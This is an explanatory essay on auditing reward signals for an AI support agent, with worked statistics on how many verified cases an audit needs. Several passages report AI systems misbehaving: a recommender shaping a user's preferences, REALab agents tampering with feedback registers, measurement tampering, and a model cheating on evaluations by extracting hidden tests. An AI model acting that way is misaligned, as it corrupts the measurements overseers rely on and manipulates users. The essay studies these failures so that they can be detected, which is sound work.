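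It is easier to judge whether a customer's problem has gone away than who should get a kidney, so these rates don't apply to the support desk, but the design does. If the company asked some customers the same question twice on one day and again a month later, the rate of reversals within the day would estimate the noise, and a higher rate after a month would suggest that the standard had changed. The company can mostly make up for noise with extra calls, but not for a changed standard, because that changes what the calls measure.

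The agent itself may change the standard by which customers judge a problem solved. Suppose that after months of brief replies, 5% of customers come to regard a link to a help page as a solution. They close their tickets and tell callers that they are satisfied. The callers record 78% solved, the same as at baseline, but the original standard would give 73%. These customers want less than they used to, but they hold no false belief that payment records could correct, so the records don't help in this case.

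*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this situation. Its dynamic reward MDP adds a parameter θ for the person's state of mind, gives each θ its own reward function, and lets the agent's actions change θ. In one example, a recommender system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each taken at the time of exposure, loses 100 on the first step, regains it on the second and is ahead from the third.

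If an auditor interviews Bob at that point, he will sincerely say that the recommendations are excellent. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking him again at intervals doesn't necessarily help, because he may ask for things to stay as they are. No one can work out from the mathematics whether Bob's earlier or later preferences are right, since the same numbers could describe a reluctant pupil whose tutor gets him to love algebra.

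Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose evaluation counts, including using the person's initial, current or final preferences. Each one either risked rewarding undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many settings. The support desk's auditor has to make the same kind of choice. The agent has declined by the customers' original standard, which the flag hides, but it is doing well by their present standard. More phone calls would make both figures more precise but wouldn't settle which one the company should care about.

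An audit can at least show that a standard is changing. The company can keep a dated copy of its old checklist and score the same tickets with both versions. To find out whether the agent caused the change, the company needs to know how customers' expectations would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues likewise define influence as a departure from how the person's reward function would have evolved if the system had done nothing. The expectations of customers who have dealt only with human staff would give a rough estimate.

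*Constructive Alignment* (2026) later generalized the argument. If satisfying expressed preferences is the only test, a system that respects people's agency looks the same as one that wins compliance by shaping what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the argument from a single user to a whole population, whose values may drift with the culture or change between generations. A comparison group is harder to find in that case because the system may also influence people who never use it, through those who do.

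### Who audits the audit?

The company can't be sure that its callers are right just by having a second team phone some of the same customers, because someone would then have to check the second team. Agreement among the teams doesn't end this regress, since they might all be wrong in the same way. In Theorem 19 the regress ends at the states assumed to be safe, and the designers have to make sure that they are.

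The company can't have certainty, as the sceptic says, but it only wants to know whether a 5-point fall came from the log or from the tickets. For that, it is enough that the callers and the log fail in different ways. Suppose that in every period, 3% of customers say "solved" out of politeness when it isn't true. The callers record 81% at baseline, 76% in case A and 81% in case B. All three figures are too high, but comparing each case with the baseline still gives the right answer.

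The company needs calls from before the fall as a baseline, because a stable bias cancels out of a measured change but stays in any single measurement. If it made its first calls after the fall, in case A it could only compare their 76% with the flag's 75%, and it would suspect that the log was losing a few clicks.

The company still has to assume that whatever broke the log did not also change what customers tell the callers. This is a smaller assumption than trusting the log, and people can examine it by listing everything the log and the calls share, such as a database, a software release, a supplier or the agent itself. Because the list may miss something, a third kind of check, such as logging in to a customer's account and trying the feature that failed, is usually more useful than another round of calls.

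### Outcomes that no human can judge

In the cases so far, someone could always find out what had happened with enough effort. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) considers cases where nobody can. It defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements at once to create the illusion of a good result. The paper divides cases into a trusted set, simple enough for people to be sure the measurements match the truth, and an untrusted set, where the measurements may be false. People can't audit a sample of the untrusted set, because it consists of the cases they don't understand.

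One of their four datasets contains short Python programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that holds a diamond. Three measurements report the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and its printed contents. In one example, a hard rock has replaced the diamond, and altered code produces the right shine and printout. A language model learns to predict the measurements. The task is then to use that model to determine whether the diamond is really there, without any true labels from the untrusted set. The researchers wrote the programs, so they knew the truth and used it for scoring.

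One of their methods uses failed tampering. When the three measurements disagree, something has interfered with at least one of them. A classifier that learns to recognise these cases from the model's internal activations may also recognise cases where the interference reached all three. This worked better than simple baselines on three of the four datasets, though far from perfectly. On the fourth, the task was to tell whether a function that passes its tests is correct, and no method came close to a classifier trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues consider this dataset the closest to a problem that practitioners will soon face, and it is also the most like an ordinary verifier.

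In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. Detectors learned what the models' activations looked like on easy Alice questions, then tried to pick out the Bob answers among hard questions. The best method averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on the other, where chance is 0.5. On the weaker model's non-arithmetic tasks, many detectors were close to chance. Detection had looked easier in an earlier version with only two names, probably because the detectors picked up on the names themselves.

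Such detectors measure how much a new case differs from the trusted ones. This makes it hard to tell corruption from change, because new kinds of ticket also differ from old ones. In case A, a detector might mark the extra hard tickets as suspicious, and the company would wrongly conclude that the channel was corrupted. Adding hard tickets with known outcomes to the trusted set would reduce this risk, but someone would first have to be able to judge them.

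## What an audit compares, and the verdicts it allows

The gap is the reported reward minus the true one, so over any set of tickets

average r̂ = average r + average gap

Subtracting this equation for one period from the same equation for a later period gives the identity on which the method rests:

change in average r̂ = change in average r + change in average gap

This is arithmetic, so it needs no assumption about how the channel works or why anything changed, and it holds for rewards on any scale. Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote that one could define a corrupt reward MDP by its true and reported reward functions alone, leaving the corruption function implicit in the difference. Auditors likewise compare the true reward that goes into the channel with the reported reward that comes out.

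The company already knows the left side of the identity from the flags on all its tickets. It estimates the two terms on the right by calling a random sample of customers. It can also use the flags in the sample to check whether the sample is typical. If 80% of all tickets have a flag of 1 but only 70% of the audited ones do, the audited tickets are probably not typical, and the company should find out why before using the results. The company cannot tell from the sum whether the checklist became stricter between the periods, because a stricter checklist lowers the true rate and raises the gap by the same amount.

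### Four verdicts

Each term on the right has either moved or stayed where it was, so there are four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Change in flag rate | Change in true rate | Change in gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither moved | 0 | 0 | 0 | Baseline repeated |
| World only | −5 | −5 | 0 | Case A |
| Channel only | −5 | 0 | −5 | Case B |
| Both | 0 | −5 | +5 | Case C |

If the flag rate has moved, the true rate, the gap, or both must have moved too. If it has stayed level, either nothing moved or the true rate and the gap moved by equal and opposite amounts, as in case C. The company therefore has a reason to call customers even in months when the flag rate is level. Because the calls reach only a sample of customers, "has not moved" can only mean that any movement was too small for that number of calls to detect.

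"World only" is shorthand, because the true rate also depends on the agent. A bad update that made the agent worse at the same tickets could also cause the 5-point fall. To check, the company can have the version of the agent from before the fall answer some of today's tickets, and call those customers as well. If the old version also solves 73%, the tickets have changed, but if it solves 78%, the update caused the fall.

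When both terms have moved, the order of the remedies matters. In case C, the company should repair or replace the flag before it retrains the agent. The agent does need to improve, but retraining it on the present flag would reward it for the 7% of tickets that customers closed in frustration.

### Errors that cancel

A wrong acceptance adds a point to the gap and a wrong rejection takes one away, so an average gap can stay the same while the channel gets much worse. Suppose the logging fault of case B arrives in the same month as an increase in customers who give up:

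| Share of all tickets | Baseline | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, flag 1 | 78% | 73% |
| Solved, flag 0 | 0% | 5% |
| Unsolved, flag 1 | 2% | 7% |
| Unsolved, flag 0 | 20% | 15% |

In both columns, the true rate is 78%, the flag rate is 80% and the gap is +2 points, so neither term has changed on average. But 12% of the flags are now wrong, up from 2%, and the agent learns from individual flags. In every 100 replies, it now misses the reward for 5 good ones and gets it for 7 bad ones.

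This shows up in the disagreement rate, which rises from 2% to 12%, but the rate doesn't show the direction of the errors. It is 7% in both case B and case C, even though their errors run in opposite directions and need different repairs. The company should therefore count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. For a reward on a finer scale, it should average the positive gaps and the negative gaps separately.

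A small average gap can also include reports that are badly wrong. At the support desk, an average gap of 2 points comes from 2 tickets in 100 on which the flag is as wrong as it can be. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the reported reward is always within a small distance of the true one, but didn't, because all their examples violate that assumption.

### A gap that grows with no new fault

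It is tempting to read "the gap moved" as "something in the channel broke". That doesn't follow, and even case A shows why if one looks closely. Harder tickets raise the share of customers with an unsolved problem from 22% to 27%. At baseline, one in eleven of them clicks "close". If one in eleven still does so after the change, accepted errors rise from 2% of all tickets to about 2.5%. The gap has grown by half a point although the log works and customers behave as they always did. (Case A avoids this by holding accepted errors at exactly 2% of all tickets.)

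The effect is much larger when the channel is more accurate on some kinds of case than on others. Suppose the desk's tickets divide into easy and hard in different proportions from before, 90% easy and 10% hard, and that a product launch changes the mix to 40% easy and 60% hard. Within each group, nothing changes:

| | Easy tickets | Hard tickets | All tickets, 90/10 mix | All tickets, 40/60 mix |
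|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly solved | 79% | 69% | 78% | 73% |
| Wrongly accepted | 1% | 11% | 2% | 7% |
| Flag reads "resolved" | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The average gap is the sum of each group's gap multiplied by its share of the tickets. It is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 points before the launch and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 11 = 7 points afterwards. The totals match baseline and case C, so the verdict is "both", but an engineer looking for the fault would find none. Likewise, in the corrupt reward MDP, a fixed corruption function can produce a different average gap when the agent spends its time in different states.

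To separate a change in the mix from a change in the channel, the analyst first compares the gaps group by group. Here they are 1 and 11 points in both periods, which points to the mix. She can then put a number on it by reweighting, which means combining the new gaps with the old shares. The result, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11, is 2 points, and the calculation divides the rise of 5 points in two:

- from the channel: reweighted gap − old gap = 2 − 2 = 0
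- from the mix: new gap − reweighted gap = 7 − 2 = 5

If a fault had instead raised accepted errors by 5 points in each group while the mix stayed at 90/10, the new gaps would be 6 and 16, the reweighted gap would be 7, and the channel would account for the whole rise. Both causes can also contribute. If the mix moves only to 65/35 and accepted errors rise by 2.5 points in each group, the overall gap is again 7 but the reweighted gap is 4.5, so the channel and the mix account for 2.5 points each.

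The division depends on which mix is used when a fault affects one group more than another. If accepted errors on hard tickets rise from 11% to 21% and those on easy tickets stay at 1%, the fault adds 1 point under the old mix and 6 points under the new one. Both numbers are correct. The old mix is the natural choice for measuring how much the channel has changed, and the new mix for measuring how much harm the fault is doing now. If the gap fell on easy tickets and rose on hard ones, the two changes could cancel under one of the mixes, so reweighting shouldn't replace the comparison within groups.

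Even when reweighting gives a clean result, the flag may not be good enough. After the launch, 7% of flags are wrong, and the agent trains on those errors whatever their cause. The company has no fault to repair, but it may well need a better flag for hard tickets.

### When nobody knows the right groups

All of this depends on grouping the tickets by difficulty. Suppose the company records each ticket's product but not its difficulty, and the share of hard tickets rises equally for every product. The gap within each product then grows from 2 to 7 points. Reweighting by product leaves it at 7, and an analyst who trusts the calculation will wrongly report a fault in the log.

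Other groupings fail for different reasons. If tickets are grouped by product, those about a product that did not exist in the old period have an old share of zero, so reweighting drops them, however bad their flags are. Grouping by the number of messages exchanged, as a stand-in for difficulty, makes the groups depend partly on how well the agent did, because customers write back when a reply has failed. Group membership would then change whenever the agent's performance changed.

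If the company kept the text of its audited tickets, it can partly fix this afterwards. Someone who doesn't know the dates can grade the old and new tickets for difficulty, and the analyst can then compare tickets of the same grade. This is probably the most useful response to a gap that has grown for no visible reason. The tickets may still differ in some way that nobody thought to grade. Finer groups reduce that risk, but each contains fewer audited tickets, and if the groups are fine enough, no new ticket has an old one to compare it with.

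Where the verifier is a program, the company can avoid this problem by running today's version on stored responses from the old period and comparing the new labels with the old ones. The responses are identical, so a change in the mix can't explain any difference. The company can't fully replay a flag that depends on customers clicking "close", but staff can test the software part by closing some test tickets and checking that each one gets its flag. In case B about one in sixteen closing clicks is lost, so a few dozen test clicks would probably reveal the fault, provided they come from the same devices and app versions that customers use.

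### An agent that moves towards the errors

The launch changed which tickets arrived, but the agent can produce the same totals with unchanged tickets by changing its replies. The table describes this case if its "easy tickets" column is relabeled "replies with instructions" and its "hard tickets" column is relabeled "replies with soothing apologies". Accepted errors then make up 1% of replies with instructions and 11% of replies with apologies. If the agent increases the share of tickets that get apologies from 10% to 60%, accepted errors rise from 2% to 7%, the true rate falls from 78% to 73%, and the flag stays at 80%.

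The choice of groups now determines what the analyst finds. If she groups by kind of ticket, the gap has grown within groups, and she suspects the log. If she groups by kind of reply, the gaps within groups are constant and reweighting brings the total back to 2 points. She correctly clears the log, but she might dismiss the change of mix as harmless when the agent has begun to favour replies that get tickets closed without solving them. Unlike the product launch, which happened once, this shift may continue while the agent is still training.

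Running the old version of the agent on today's tickets helps here too. If the gap on them is 2 points, the new replies are the cause. If the gap is 7 points, the tickets are the cause.

### Cause and intent

Even if the company traces a gap to the agent's replies, that does not show whether the agent in any sense aimed at it. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) ran into this difficulty in *REALab*, in a setting where they could measure corruption exactly. REALab is a platform for building simulated worlds in which an agent can tamper with its own feedback. Ordinary simulators pass the reward to the agent through a protected channel, but in REALab all feedback must go through a register, a physical object in the simulated room that stores a number.

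The main kind of register stores a number as the distance between two blocks along one axis. To write a number, the program places the offset block at the right distance from the base block's original position. To read it, the program measures the current distance between the blocks. If an agent pushes the offset block, the number is wrong only until the next write, but if it pushes the base block, every later reading is wrong, even after new writes.

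The measure of corruption is the difference between the value written to a register and the value read from it afterwards. At the support desk, the value written would be the customer's click and the value read would be the flag in the log. Comparing the two would find the lost clicks of case B but miss the accepted errors of case C, because those customers did click "close" and the log recorded it correctly. A phone call finds both kinds of error but doesn't show where they arose. A company that also compares clicks with the log can tell whether an error arose before or after the click.

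Kumar and colleagues describe how three agents behaved in a room with apples to collect. The first learned from ordinary rewards. It ignored the apples and went straight to the registers and carried them around, because moving a register changed the reading by far more than an apple was worth. The second learned by imitating a demonstrator, and it collected apples and left the registers alone. The third received advice on the value of each action and chose the action with the best immediate reading. It collected apples until its route took it next to a register, then picked the register up.

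Kumar and colleagues write that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions its feedback mechanism needs, even though the first agent looks like a clear case of tampering. An agent with no incentive to tamper can knock a block over while exploring at random, or the blocks may shift on their own. An agent can also receive corrupted feedback and still do its task well, if that feedback was irrelevant to learning the task. Kumar and colleagues recommend looking at the amount of corruption and the true performance together, and comparing both with a baseline agent's.

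That comparison gives evidence about the agent's incentives. It doesn't establish intent, but it is more informative than a gap alone. Suppose the support agent starts adding a link that opens a new window, and some customers never return to close their tickets. The agent caused those wrong rejections, but they lower its reward, so training gave it no reason to produce them. Errors that raise the reported reward deserve more suspicion, but they don't prove that the agent sought them out, since customers may have become less patient on their own.

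In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an AI runs a trading firm whose assets are hard to value, and it makes subtle changes to the function that computes net profit. The firm could detect this by regularly selling everything. If it believed it owned $1 million in assets but could get only $10 for them, something must have corrupted the valuation. But regular sales are expensive, so the firm loses a great deal before it notices. A hurried sale of assets with few buyers also brings in less than a patient one, so the audit itself would cause part of any gap.

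### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

In the cases so far, someone who found a wrong report could also find the right one. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found this harder when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that typically take a skilled person two hours.

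GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which for METR means exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task rules out. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The rate of detected cheating was higher than for any public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR calculated the time horizon from one set of runs under three ways of scoring them:

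| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The spread is large enough to matter. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic, and the highest at nearly seven working weeks.

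Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if the cheating runs count as failures, 40% if METR discards them and 70% if they count as successes. Only counting them as successes puts the task within the model's 50% horizon. If all ten runs had cheated, the rate would be 0% with cheating counted as failure and 100% with it counted as success, and discarding the runs would leave no data. Something similar happened with several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the estimate that discards cheating runs has an upper limit of more than five working years.

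In one sense METR knew the true reward of every detected cheating run. The model had not solved the task within the rules, so the run scored 0, and scoring the runs this way gives 11.3 hours. That figure would suit someone who wanted to know how often the model does honest work under those conditions. METR wanted to know what the model is capable of, and a run where it copied the answer is poor evidence about whether it could have worked the answer out. Counting the run as a failure assumes it couldn't, and counting it as a success assumes it could (or that finding the exploit is just as impressive). Discarding it assumes the remaining runs are representative, which is doubtful if the model cheats most on the tasks it finds hardest. METR could learn more by closing the loopholes and repeating the tasks, though the model might find new ones.

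METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That judgement seems reasonable, but the trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it, and the benchmark scores came from the model's developer.

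The scores also did not show why the model cheated. METR describes the model as having overt undesirable tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour, based on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI reported. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If the rate of cheating changed after the wording did, that would therefore not necessarily mean that the model's tendencies had changed.

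The problem remains. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and found none useful. A model can't pass such a task by extracting hidden tests, but the reward now depends on the staff's judgement, which is slower to apply and harder to check against anything else.

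## How many verified cases one round needs

In case B the flag is wrong on 7% of tickets, yet a company that called ten random customers would find no wrong flag 48% of the time. The number of calls it needs depends on what it is trying to establish. Finding one example of a fault takes fewer calls than showing that the fault has become more common, and showing that a channel is sound can take more than either.

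The counts below are for a single batch of calls to random customers, with its size fixed in advance. A company that checks the results after every call and stops when they seem alarming needs different formulas, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

### Finding a fault at least once

Suppose a fault affects a share ε of all tickets. One random call misses it with probability 1 − ε, so n independent calls all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^n. If the company will accept a probability δ of missing the fault altogether, it needs (1 − ε)^n to be at most δ. Taking logarithms gives

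n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

For a fault on 1% of tickets and a δ of 5%, the right-hand side is 2.996 / 0.01005, or 298.1, so the company needs 299 calls. For a fault on 0.1% of tickets, it needs 2,995. The number of calls grows more slowly as δ falls than as the fault becomes rarer. Cutting δ from 5% to 1% raises the count for the 1% fault only from 299 to 459.

The formula suits errors that never occur while the channel works, such as wrong rejections at the support desk. These are absent at baseline and make up 5% of tickets in case B, so 59 calls have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A single wrong rejection shows that something has broken, provided the caller recorded the right answer. The same applies to test clicks. If the software loses one click in sixteen, 47 test clicks have a 95% chance of revealing the fault. The formula doesn't suit accepted errors at the support desk, because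 299 calls in a normal month would find about six of them.

### What a clean sample means

If 299 calls find no wrong rejection, a fault on 1% of tickets is hard to believe, since a sample of that size would miss it less than 5% of the time. A fault on 0.1% of tickets is still quite possible, because the same sample would miss it 74% of the time.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a shortcut for this situation in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After n operations without a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the complication rate is about 3/n, if n is above 30. The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded up. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a version that works at other confidence levels. At 99%, the limit is about 4.6/n.

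The limit assumes that the check would detect the fault in any case that has it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero harms to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the support desk's callers notice only half of the wrong rejections they come across, they will detect a 1% fault in only 0.5% of calls, so they need 598 calls.

After a clean sample, the probability that the fault rate is below 1% depends on what the company believed beforehand, so it need not be 95%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits can mislead when people use them as cautious estimates in later decisions. Suppose the company expects 10,000 tickets next month. At the upper limit, 100 of them would be wrongly rejected. A Bayesian who started out thinking every fault rate equally likely would expect 33 wrong rejections, and one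 who started with the Jeffreys prior, another common "uninformative" choice, would expect 17. The company would do better to start from what it knows about logging software.

### Telling 2% from 7%

Accepted errors occur in normal months too, so the company has to test whether wrong flags have become more common. It counts the wrong flags in a sample of n tickets and raises the alarm if there are too many. Suppose it wants to limit false alarms to at most 5% of the time when the disagreement rate is still 2%, and to raise the alarm at least 80% of the time when the rate is 7%. The 80% is the test's power.

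The share of wrong flags in a sample varies around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). If that variation follows a normal curve, the alarm threshold must lie 1.645 standard deviations above 2% to keep false alarms to 5%, and 0.842 standard deviations below 7% to give 80% power. The two distances must fit into the 5 points between the rates:

0.05 = (1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.07 × 0.93)) / √n

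The square roots in the numerator are 0.140 and 0.255, so the numerator is 0.445. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives 79.2, which rounds up to 80 calls. SAS's *The POWER Procedure* gives this formula for a single proportion, and *artbin*, which describes a program for planning clinical trials, derives the general version in the same way.

Eighty calls are too few, because the normal curve fits such small counts poorly. A healthy channel produces four or more wrong flags in 80 tickets 7.7% of the time, so the company has to set the alarm threshold at five. That lowers the false alarm rate to 2.2%, which is lower than necessary, and reduces the power to 67%. An exact binomial calculation gives 95 as the smallest sample that meets both requirements. With that sample, the company still raises the alarm at five or more wrong flags, with a 4.2% false alarm rate and 80.3% power.

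Adding a few more calls can lower the power. At 100 calls, a threshold of five wrong flags would raise a false alarm slightly more than 5% of the time, so the threshold rises to six and the power falls to 71%. SAS calls this pattern a sawtooth. From 112 calls onwards, the power stays above 80%. *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs* (A'Hern, 2001) recommends exact tables for small drug trials because the normal approximation can give anomalous results there too.

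All these counts treat the 2% as known. If the company has only a sample from before the fall, that sample has its own error, and the company needs about 210 calls in each period, by the normal approximation.

### The true rate costs more

Testing the disagreement rate shows whether the channel has changed. To learn whether the agent is really solving fewer tickets, the company needs a second test, which distinguishes a true rate of 78% from one of 73%. The difference is again 5 points, but the same formula now gives about 445 calls.

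The difference comes from the standard deviations. A yes-or-no outcome varies most when its rate is near 50% and hardly at all when its rate is near 0 or 100%. For a single ticket, the standard deviation is 0.41 at a true rate of 78% and 0.14 at a disagreement rate of 2%. A working channel makes few errors, but even a good agent often fails, so the test of the true rate usually needs more verified cases.

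The company can use the same calls for both tests, since each call reveals both the true outcome and whether the flag was wrong. With 445 calls, the test of the disagreement rate has a power of over 99%. With only 95, the company would probably detect the logging fault in case B, but in case A it would have no alarm from the channel and too little evidence that the agent had got worse.

### Why pairing saves calls

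The company also needs the 445 calls if it can't match answers to tickets. It then compares the percentage of all flags that read "resolved", which is 75%, with the percentage of customers in an anonymous survey who say their problem is solved. The survey figure should be 2 points lower than the flag figure in case A and 3 points higher in case B. A sample of 100 customers could easily be off by 4 points in either direction just by including more or fewer hard tickets than usual.

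If the company can match each answer to its flag, most of this luck cancels out. A sample with unusually many solved tickets also has unusually many flags of 1, and the difference between them barely moves. In symbols,

variance of (r̂ − r) = variance of r̂ + variance of r − 2 × covariance of r̂ and r

At baseline, the variance of the gap is 0.1600 + 0.1716 − 2 × 0.1560 = 0.0196, about a ninth of the variance of the true reward. With pairing, a test of whether the average gap has moved from +2 to −3 points, as in case B, needs about 82 calls. Pairing reduces the number of calls by less than ninefold because the gap varies more once the fault is present.

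People who compare language models use the same method when they give two models the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends pairing because it requires nothing extra and the covariance can in principle cancel all the noise. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also assumes paired answers, although *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as unpaired.

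*Resolution Diagnostics* is more useful on a mistake people make with ordinary sample-size calculators. If two measurements have the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ, their difference has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). Some users take a calculator's correct figure for one measurement and multiply it by 1 − ρ, which leaves out the 2 and halves the sample. In the paper's example, they would collect about 514 questions when they needed about 1,028.

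### When the auditors make mistakes

Suppose again that the callers are wrong on 5% of tickets, at random and regardless of the flag. If the flag is wrong on a share d of tickets, the callers see a disagreement when the flag is wrong and they are right, or when the flag is right and they are wrong:

observed rate = 0.95 × d + 0.05 × (1 − d)

A true disagreement rate of 2% then shows up as 6.8%, and one of 7% as 11.3%. The formula for the number of calls gives 229, almost three times the earlier 80. Part of the increase comes from the smaller difference, now 4.5 points, but most comes from the callers' mistakes, which outnumber the flag's errors at baseline by more than two to one.

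The test of the true rate suffers much less:

| Normal approximation, 5% false alarms, 80% power | Perfect callers | Callers wrong on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate, 2% against 7% | 80 calls | 229 calls |
| True rate, 78% against 73% | about 445 calls | about 590 calls |

The company can recover most of the loss by having a second caller check only the tickets on which the first caller and the flag disagree. If it counts a flag as wrong only when both callers say so, and the callers make mistakes independently, the observed rates become 2.05% and 6.55%. The number of calls needed drops to 97 first calls and about 7 to 11 second calls. A second call won't help when a customer says "solved" out of politeness, since he will probably say it to both callers.

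The callers' mistakes also complicate the search for a single instance. If all the flags in a sample of 299 tickets were correct, the callers would still report about 15 disagreements, so the company would have to confirm each one before treating it as a fault.

More calls do not help if the callers' error rate changes. If it rises from 5% to 7% while the flag stays the same, the observed disagreement rate rises from 6.8% to 8.7%. With a large enough sample, the company will detect that increase with great confidence and look for the fault in the wrong place.

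### Testing within groups

When the mix of tickets may have changed, the company has to compare errors within each group. In the example where the flag wrongly accepts 1% of easy tickets and 11% of hard ones, suppose a fault adds 5 percentage points to both rates. The company now runs two tests, one per group. To keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, it can allow each test a 2.5% chance (the Bonferroni correction), which replaces 1.645 in the formula with 1.960.

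For easy tickets, telling 1% from 6% takes 63 calls. For hard tickets, telling 11% from 16% takes 340, because errors are already common there and their number varies more. The total is 403, about five times the 80 calls for all tickets together. (The exact count for the easy group is 91, since the normal curve fits badly when a healthy sample contains less than one wrong flag on average.)

These figures assume that the company chooses how many tickets of each kind to check. If only 10% of tickets are hard and the company calls customers without regard to difficulty, it needs 3,400 calls to reach 340 hard tickets.

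Separate tests can also save calls. Suppose the fault affects only hard tickets, raising their error rate from 11% to 21%. If 10% of tickets are hard, the overall disagreement rate rises from 2% to 3%, and a test of all tickets together needs about 1,400 calls to detect the increase. A test of the hard tickets alone needs 92, even with the Bonferroni correction.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found the same effect in a system that monitors the quality of a language model's answers. A cheap automatic judge scores every answer, and a more expensive judge scores a sample. Li introduced a mild decline, confined to one topic, in a quality that the cheap judge could not detect. A test that pooled all topics never detected the decline, whether the expensive judge scored 10, 20 or 30 percent of the answers. A monitor with a separate test for each topic detected it at those rates.

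The choice therefore depends on where the company expects the fault to be. If it has no idea, a reasonable compromise is to check a minimum number of tickets in each large group and accept that faults in very small groups will go unnoticed.

### Showing that the channel is intact

Suppose the company makes 30 calls, finds no significant rise in wrong flags and declares the log sound. With 30 calls, a rise is significant only if three or more flags are wrong. A healthy channel produces fewer than three wrong flags 98% of the time, but the faulty channel in case B also does so 65% of the time. Finding no significant rise therefore multiplies the odds that the channel is healthy by only 0.98/0.65, or about 1.5.

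*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls the company's inference a fundamental misinterpretation that persists across the sciences despite repeated warnings. No ordinary test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that any difference is too small to matter, once someone has decided how large a difference would matter. The usual procedure, described by Lakens (2017) in *Equivalence Tests*, sets a lower and an upper bound and runs a one-sided test against each. If both tests reject, the difference lies between the bounds.

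Only the upper bound matters for the disagreement rate, because an improvement in the flag is not a problem. The company now starts by assuming the channel is faulty and collects evidence against that assumption. If the true disagreement rate is still 2%, it takes about 116 calls to rule out a rate of 7% at the same error levels as before, and about 485 to rule out 4%.

The average gap can move in either direction, so we need to test for both a rise and a fall. Showing that it is within 2 points of its baseline takes about 420 calls if it hasn't moved at all. A margin of 1 point takes about 1,680 calls, because halving the margin quadruples the count.

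The company has to set the margin before it sees the results, or it could always pick one wide enough to pass. It should base the margin on the consequences of errors, for example the error rate at which retraining on the flags would start to make the agent worse. That rate is hard to find, but if the company skips this step, its margin is in effect the smallest difference its sample can detect.

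Some results support neither conclusion. If the company makes 95 calls and finds three wrong flags, it has too few for an alarm. But a channel with a 7% error rate would produce three or fewer wrong flags about 9% of the time, so the company can't rule out that error rate at the 5% level. The audit is therefore inconclusive, and the company needs a larger one.

### Using the flags on all the other tickets

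So far the test of the true rate has used only the tickets that the callers checked. The company also has a flag for every other ticket, and the flags are mostly right. Subtracting the average gap from the average flag gives an estimate of the true rate:

estimated true rate = average flag over all other tickets − average gap in the audited sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine-learning predictions. The estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are, because the audited sample corrects their bias. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that for simple averages this is an old method, which survey statisticians call the difference estimator. Their paper extends it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

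With n audited tickets and N others, the variance of the estimate is

variance of r̂ / N + variance of (r̂ − r) / n

At baseline, the support desk has 100 audited tickets and 10,000 others. The audits alone give a 95% confidence interval of ±8.1 points for the true rate. The combined estimate gives 1.96 × √(0.16/10,000 + 0.0196/100), or ±2.9 points. As in the paired test, the gain in precision comes from the small variance of the gap.

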